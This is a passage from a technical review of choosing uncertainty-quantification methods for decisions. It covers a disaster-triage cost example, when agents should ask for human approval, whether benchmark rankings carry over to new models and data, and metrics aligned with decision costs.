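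Engineers who don't know the costs of a decision can calibrate estimates for a whole class of possible costs. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) uses the example of someone who takes an umbrella when the chance of rain is above 25%. If the forecasts are suitably calibrated, each person can choose the cut-off that fits their own costs. But this relies on a person's costs being the same every day. Suppose that when the forecast is 30%, it rains on 20% of workdays and 55% of weekend days. The forecast is calibrated over the whole week, since the average is 30%, but someone with a 25% cut-off who goes out only on workdays should leave her umbrella at home.

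*Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (2025) gives a stronger reason to rely on decision calibration. The paper proves that if a decision-maker knows only that her forecasts pass this test, acting as if they were correct gives her the lowest worst-case expected loss of any rule based on the forecasts alone. One forecaster can offer this guarantee for several decision problems at once, and it still holds if the forecaster passes further calibration tests.

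Calibrating for a broad class of decisions takes a lot of computation. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows that decision calibration is computationally inefficient, and notes that Zhao and colleagues had proved only that it needs a manageable amount of data. In practice, Zhao and colleagues search only approximately for the worst division of forecasts, which may miss some errors. A company that knows its customers face only a few decisions can avoid much of this computation by calibrating for those alone.

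Engineers can also leave the forecasts unchanged and move the cut-off, which avoids misleading anyone else who uses the forecasts. *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (2022) calculates how far to move it when the calibration error could be as large as a given limit. The change matters most for cut-offs near 0% or 100%, where one kind of error is much worse than the other. For example, a doctor who considers a missed disease 49 times as bad as an unnecessary test should normally test when the chance of disease is above 2%. If a reported 1% could really be anything from 0% to 6%, testing is safer. Counting an unnecessary test as 1 unit of harm, testing could cause at most 1 unit more expected harm than not testing, whereas not testing could cause up to 2 units more than testing.

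When users change, a system could keep updating its model of them from feedback. Straitouri and colleagues suggest estimating an expert's success this way but leave it to future work. The feedback would often be incomplete, because decisions affect which outcomes the system sees. A player who keeps her $20 never learns what was in the box, so a system that learns only from opened boxes gets no evidence about the ones she left closed on its advice.

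## How do the classifications help in choosing a method?

An engineer has to pick a method before tuning it to a decision. Canal and colleagues designed their axes to help with this choice and turn them into a five-step procedure, which they present as typical.

1. The engineer lists methods that suit the AI task and the access she has to the model. Their rule that a trained model leaves only methods added after training is too strict, as explained earlier. She drops any method that would make the predictions much less accurate.
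2. She chooses the form of the report, such as one confidence score or a full set of probabilities, according to what the decision-maker can use.
3. She looks up how the remaining methods score on generic metrics in published comparisons.
4. She finds the settings she can adjust, such as a temperature or the error rate of a prediction set, and derives a criterion for tuning them from the costs of the decision.
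5. She tunes the settings and tests the result by its expected decision cost.

Costs are considered only at the fourth step, so the third step may rule out a method that would have led to the least costly decisions.

### The disaster example

Canal and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a disaster in which a drone photographs the area and a program sorts the people it finds into four states: healthy, delayed (injured but able to wait), immediate (needing urgent treatment) and expectant (unlikely to survive). For each person, a human operator does nothing, sends medical staff or orders an evacuation. The table gives the costs.

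| True state | No action | Send staff | Evacuate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0 | 30 | 100 |
| Delayed | 50 | 0 | 30 |
| Immediate | 100 | 5 | 0 |
| Expectant | 50 | 10 | 20 |

Suppose the program gives one person probabilities of 0.80, 0.08, 0.10 and 0.02 for the four states. The expected cost of doing nothing is

0.08 × 50 + 0.10 × 100 + 0.02 × 50 = 15

Sending staff has an expected cost of 24.7, so someone who minimizes expected cost does nothing. Suppose the engineer then applies temperature scaling, the method Canal and colleagues arrive at for this case. The second row shows the result at a temperature of 2.

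| Temperature | Healthy | Delayed | Immediate | Expectant | Cost of no action | Cost of sending staff | Cost of evacuating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.02 | **15.0** | 24.7 | 82.8 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 32.3 | **18.2** | 61.6 |

"Healthy" is still the most probable state, but the best action is now to send staff, a change that happens at a temperature of about 1.3. Only labelled examples can show which temperature is better. Sending staff costs 9.7 more per person than doing nothing if the original probabilities are accurate, but 14.1 less if the softened ones are.

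The display in the example has room for one number, so the operator sees "healthy, 80%" or "healthy, 55%" instead of four probabilities. The operator also doesn't calculate expected costs. Canal and colleagues assume that the engineer has a model of how operators respond to each label and score, perhaps fitted to records of past decisions. She then picks the temperature that gives the lowest average cost given those responses.

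Showing a single number loses information even if the operator is perfectly rational. For a person labelled healthy, the best action given the costs is to do nothing when the score is above 76% and to send staff when it is below 57%. Between these limits, the best action depends on the probabilities of the other labels, which the operator doesn't see. At 70%, if the remaining 30% belongs to "expectant", doing nothing costs 15 and sending staff costs 24. If it belongs to "immediate", doing nothing costs 30 and sending staff costs 22.5.

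The choice of display in the second step can therefore limit how well any method performs in the fifth. An engineer who finds such a limit should go back and change the display, for example by adding the probability of "immediate". Because the axes constrain each other, the steps work better as a loop than as a sequence.

In a second example, a surveillance drone decides for itself whether to follow a vehicle or keep scanning the area. The penalty is 50 for following a friendly military vehicle, 75 for following a civilian one and 100 for failing to follow an enemy one. The drone needs all three probabilities for the same reason as the appointment-booking program described earlier, so Canal and colleagues choose decision calibration, although the task and the trained model are otherwise similar to those in the first example.

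Both examples are hypothetical. Canal and colleagues did not train a model or collect operators' decisions, and they made up the cost tables, though they say that a domain expert should set real ones. The examples therefore show how to follow the procedure but not how well it works.

The choice of costs can matter as much as the choice of method. If ignoring someone in urgent need had a cost of 200 instead of 100, the expected cost of doing nothing in the first example would rise from 15 to 25. Sending staff, at 24.7, would then be slightly better even at a temperature of 1. The table gives evacuating a healthy person the same cost as ignoring someone who urgently needs treatment, which many experts would dispute. An engineer can repeat the comparison with several plausible cost tables. If the same method comes out best each time, the exact values matter less.

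### Choosing a method for an agent

Lin and colleagues give separate advice for language-model agents, based on four considerations.

The first is access to the model, which determines whether the engineer can use white-box methods or only black-box ones.

The second is how much computation each step allows. Drawing *k* samples at each of *T* steps takes *k* × *T* generations, so five samples at each of 50 steps would take 250. Asking for a confidence score adds only about one line of text per step. Agreement between samples is also harder to measure for actions than for answers. For example, different database queries may return the same result, and a repeated query may return something new if the data have changed.

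Third, the engineer considers what the estimate will trigger. A score that only adds a note to a log can be less accurate than one that blocks an irreversible action. Lin and colleagues recommend comparing the expected result of intervening with the expected result of letting the agent continue:

advantage of intervening = E[*U* | intervene] − E[*U* | continue]

Here *U* measures how well the task turns out, including any loss from the intervention itself. Suppose two agents each have a 30% chance of making a mistake in their next action, and asking a person always prevents the mistake but lowers *U* by 1. One agent is about to open a file, and opening the wrong one would lower *U* by 2. Asking prevents an average loss of 0.6, so its advantage is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4. The other agent is about to send an email, and sending it to the wrong person would lower *U* by 50, so the advantage of asking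 is 15 − 1 = 14. A rule based only on the risk of failure would treat both agents the same way.

Finally, the choice depends on whether the engineer has labelled runs from the setting where the agent will work. Lin and colleagues tested how much such runs help, using 300 runs on HotpotQA. They fitted two estimators, one that corrected the agent's stated forecasts and one that used only the step number. With 25 labelled runs, both were better calibrated than the uncorrected forecasts in about three quarters of random splits, and with 200 they almost always were.

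More labels did not improve discrimination. The best ranking came from multiplying the agent's stated confidences for its steps, which requires no labels, although such products can be badly calibrated. An engineer deciding which runs to review first could rank them by this product. If she needs a probability of success to compare with costs, a corrected forecast is better.

### From situation to method

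The table combines these guides with the results from earlier sections. Each method in it is a starting point for a comparison on the engineer's own data.

| Situation | Method to try first | Reason | What to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trained classifier shows a person one score | Temperature scaling | It has one setting and keeps the predicted labels | Calibration near the score at which the person acts |
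| An expert wants a short list of answers | Conformal prediction | It guarantees average coverage with any model if the data stay similar | Size of the sets and coverage in each important group |
| The system may decline to answer | Total uncertainty, based on the same loss as the task | It estimates the expected loss of each answer | Errors that remain at the planned rate of refusals |
| Inputs from new classes are likely | Ensemble disagreement based on log loss, compared with MSP | Members often disagree about unfamiliar inputs | Detection of the kinds of change the engineer expects |
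| People can label only a few more examples | Ensemble disagreement about the top label | A new label helps most when plausible models give different answers | Accuracy gained per label |
| A program weighs several costs | All the probabilities, with decision calibration | The best action can depend on every probability | Predicted cost against actual cost |
| A language model returns only text | Stated confidence, averaged over several answers | It needs no internal access, and averaging often reduces overconfidence | Ranking and calibration on the intended questions |
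| A language model also returns token probabilities | Probability of the whole answer, if answers are short | It adds almost no computation | Comparison with agreement among samples |
| An agent can take irreversible actions | A cheap score at each step, plus human approval for risky actions | Repeating a run could repeat the harm | Results after interventions, early and late in the run |
| A robot has to accept or refuse a job | Simulated outcomes, with reassessment after surprises | The forecast covers the whole task | Match between the robot's model and its surroundings |

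*Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which studies neural networks that stand in for slow engineering simulations, also concludes that no method should be the default for every use. It points out that multiplying all the uncertainty scores by the same positive number may correct the width of an interval, but it leaves the order of the scores unchanged, so it won't help a reviewer decide which cases to check first.

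The advice about declining to answer also depends on the quality of the ensemble. Hofman and colleagues warn that poor estimates of the expected loss make the ranking of cases less reliable.

For language models that give short answers, Hobelsberger and colleagues recommend the probability of the answer when ranking matters most, and CoCoA when a later step needs a calibrated score. They also suggest saving money on stated confidence by asking for five answers in one call, which worked about as well as making five separate calls, with an average difference in AUROC of about 0.03.

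They tested what happens when a system accepts only answers with a CoCoA confidence above 0.8.

| Task | Accuracy, all answers | Accuracy, accepted answers | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions | 79% | 91% | 33% |
| Reading comprehension | 89% | 96% | 72% |
| Trivia | 61% | 87% | 53% |
| School mathematics | 68% | 89% | 39% |

Accuracy rose on every task, but the same cut-off rejected two thirds of the yes/no answers and only about a quarter of the reading answers. An engineer also can't copy the cut-off to another system, because Hobelsberger and colleagues convert raw uncertainty to confidence using the lowest and nearly the highest values in each test set. The same answer could therefore get a different confidence if the other questions changed.

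### Do published results carry over?

The third step of the procedure assumes that a method's published results will predict its performance on a new problem. *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption for models that read a screenshot and choose where to click. The study applied 27 methods to four open models on four datasets. For each of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, it ranked the methods by how well they detected wrong clicks.

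The rankings were similar across combinations, with an average correlation of 0.705. The highest correlation, 0.969, was between two datasets for the same model. An engineer who changes the task but not the model can therefore use earlier results as a guide.

The results did not carry over to commercial models. Researchers cannot see these models' internal values, so only eight of the methods could be used. Kumar and colleagues compared the rankings for the largest open model with those for three commercial models. The correlations averaged 0.08 and ranged from −0.76 to 0.88.

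The two averages are not directly comparable. Methods that read internal values came first in 13 of the 16 open combinations, so removing them also removed much of what the rankings had in common. But the results for single methods confirm that the model matters. On one dataset, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.966 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.556 for GPT-5.4 and 0.524 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The best method also depended on the purpose. In 14 of the 16 open combinations, the method that best detected wrong clicks was not the best at ranking them by distance from the target. Kumar and colleagues advise engineers to reuse a short list of methods when only the dataset changes, and to rank the methods again on their own labelled examples when the model or their access to it changes.

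Published comparisons can also unfairly favor methods that use more computation. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) attributes much of the apparent benefit of ensembles to their extra training, and recommends comparing methods that use the same amount of computation.

### Do tuning gains carry over?

An engineer who tests methods on her own data can still choose badly if conditions change later. In *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026) compared 12 methods for predicting quantities such as the strength of concrete. Each method produced intervals designed to contain the true value 95% of the time. They tuned the methods on data from the original conditions, then tested them under the same conditions, a mild shift and a severe shift. In most of the severe tests,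 the new data lay entirely outside the training range, such as concrete older than any in the training data.

Under the original conditions, the four conformal methods covered at least 94.6% of the true values on every dataset. Under severe shift, the 11 methods that always give an interval each covered between 40% and 75% on average. Lawal and colleagues found no reliable difference in how these methods ranked, although a test with only seven datasets could easily miss one.

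Tuning had the same weakness. Settings that improved the results on the original data also tended to help under mild shift, but under severe shift the correlation between improvement on the original data and improvement on the shifted data was only 0.04. For example, tuning a Gaussian process raised its coverage from 8% to 48% when predicting the heating needs of buildings with more glass than any in the training data. For ships moving faster than any in the training data, tuning lowered the coverage from 100% to 80%. The original 100% coverage was not useful, though, because the intervals were twice as wide as the full range of true values.

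The twelfth method, a weighted form of conformal prediction, gives more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new data. When too few examples do, it returns an infinite interval instead of an answer. It did this in 85% of cases under severe shift. Lawal and colleagues consider this appropriate when the calibration data contain no information about the new conditions. A hospital or factory that chose such a method would need a plan for handling the unanswered cases.

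Ordinary validation may not reveal that a method will do worse in another season. For an air-quality sensor, the Gaussian process's prediction intervals covered at least 93% of held-out readings from the months before December but only 69% to 74% of those from December to March. An engineer who expects seasonal changes should therefore test her chosen method on a season kept out of both training and tuning.

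### Do generic metrics identify useful methods?

Even a published comparison on the right data may rank methods by the wrong quantity. In *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification*, Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues (2026) examined which decisions the usual metrics favor.

Suppose a false alarm costs *c* and a missed disease costs 1 − *c*. A doctor who minimizes expected cost treats a patient when the probability of disease is above *c*. If a model gives a diseased patient a probability of 0.7, the doctor misses the disease when *c* is 0.7 or higher. Adding up the cost of these misses over all values of *c*, with a constant weight of 2, gives

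2 × ∫ (1 − *c*) d*c*, from 0.7 to 1, = 0.09

This equals (1 − 0.7)², the patient's contribution to the Brier score. The Brier score is therefore the average loss from decisions when every value of *c* is equally likely. Log loss gives the most weight to values near 0 and 1, where one kind of error does almost no harm. Accuracy uses only *c* = 0.5, where both errors are equally bad. Schneider and colleagues prove that no choice of weights makes ECE rank models by their average loss in such decisions.

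They recommend choosing weights that match plausible decisions. For example, if a hospital thinks a missed disease is between 4 and 19 times as bad as a false alarm, *c* lies between 0.05 and 0.20, and the metric should put most of its weight on that range. This helps when an engineer can't say exactly how bad each error is but can rule out most possibilities.

They also tested the metrics on real economic decisions. In one case, a wind farm operator decides whether to offer electricity for the next day and pays a penalty if production differs from the offer. Schneider and colleagues ranked forecasting models by each metric and by the operator's earnings, then compared the rankings using Kendall's *τ*, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. The table shows the median and the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

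| Metric | Median *τ* | Range |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | −0.24 | −0.51 to 0.12 |
| Log loss | −0.16 | −0.47 to 0.25 |
| Mean squared error | 0.09 | −0.47 to 0.64 |
| First weighted metric | 0.16 | −0.16 to 0.38 |
| Second weighted metric | 0.16 | −0.11 to 0.42 |

If there are no ties, a *τ* of −0.24 means that ECE ranked 38% of pairs of models in the right order, which is worse than guessing. The weighted metrics were better but still weak, at 58%. An engineer who can simulate the operator's earnings should compare methods by those earnings directly.

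In *ECUASₙ* (2026), a classifier of news articles did better than a naive system when scored by log loss, but not when its decisions were scored. On a scale where the naive system scores 1 and lower is better, the classifier scored 0.814 by log loss and 1.005 when it could decline to answer and each refusal carried a penalty.

These results are a reason to consider costs in the third step of Canal and colleagues' procedure. Engineers who know their costs, even roughly, can recalculate published results when researchers release the individual predictions. Kumar and colleagues, for example, released their scores and outcomes for every click.

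### Has anyone tested the guides themselves?

No published experiment appears to compare engineers who follow one of these guides with engineers who choose a method in their usual way. Kumar and colleagues come closest, because they measured when a ranking of methods carries over. But their selection advice summarizes results from the 28 combinations of model and dataset they studied, so those results can't show how well the advice would work for a new model.

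A proper test would give several teams the same model, data and costs, but let only some use a guide. Researchers would then compare the cost of each team's decisions on data new to all of them. They should also include a simple default in the comparison, such as temperature scaling for every classifier. Simple methods did well in several of the comparisons described earlier, so a guide might improve on careless choices but not on a good default.

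An engineer can run a smaller test by comparing two or three methods and a default on her own cases. Suppose the difference in cost between two methods varies from case to case with a standard deviation of 30. With 144 independent cases, the standard error of the average difference is 30/√144 = 2.5, so she could barely detect a true difference of 5. Detecting a difference of 1 would take about 3,600 cases. Canal and colleagues note that many projects have little labelled data and suggest letting the system select the most informative cases for people to label. But she should use a random sample for the final comparison, because cases chosen for being informative may not represent the ones the system will handle.
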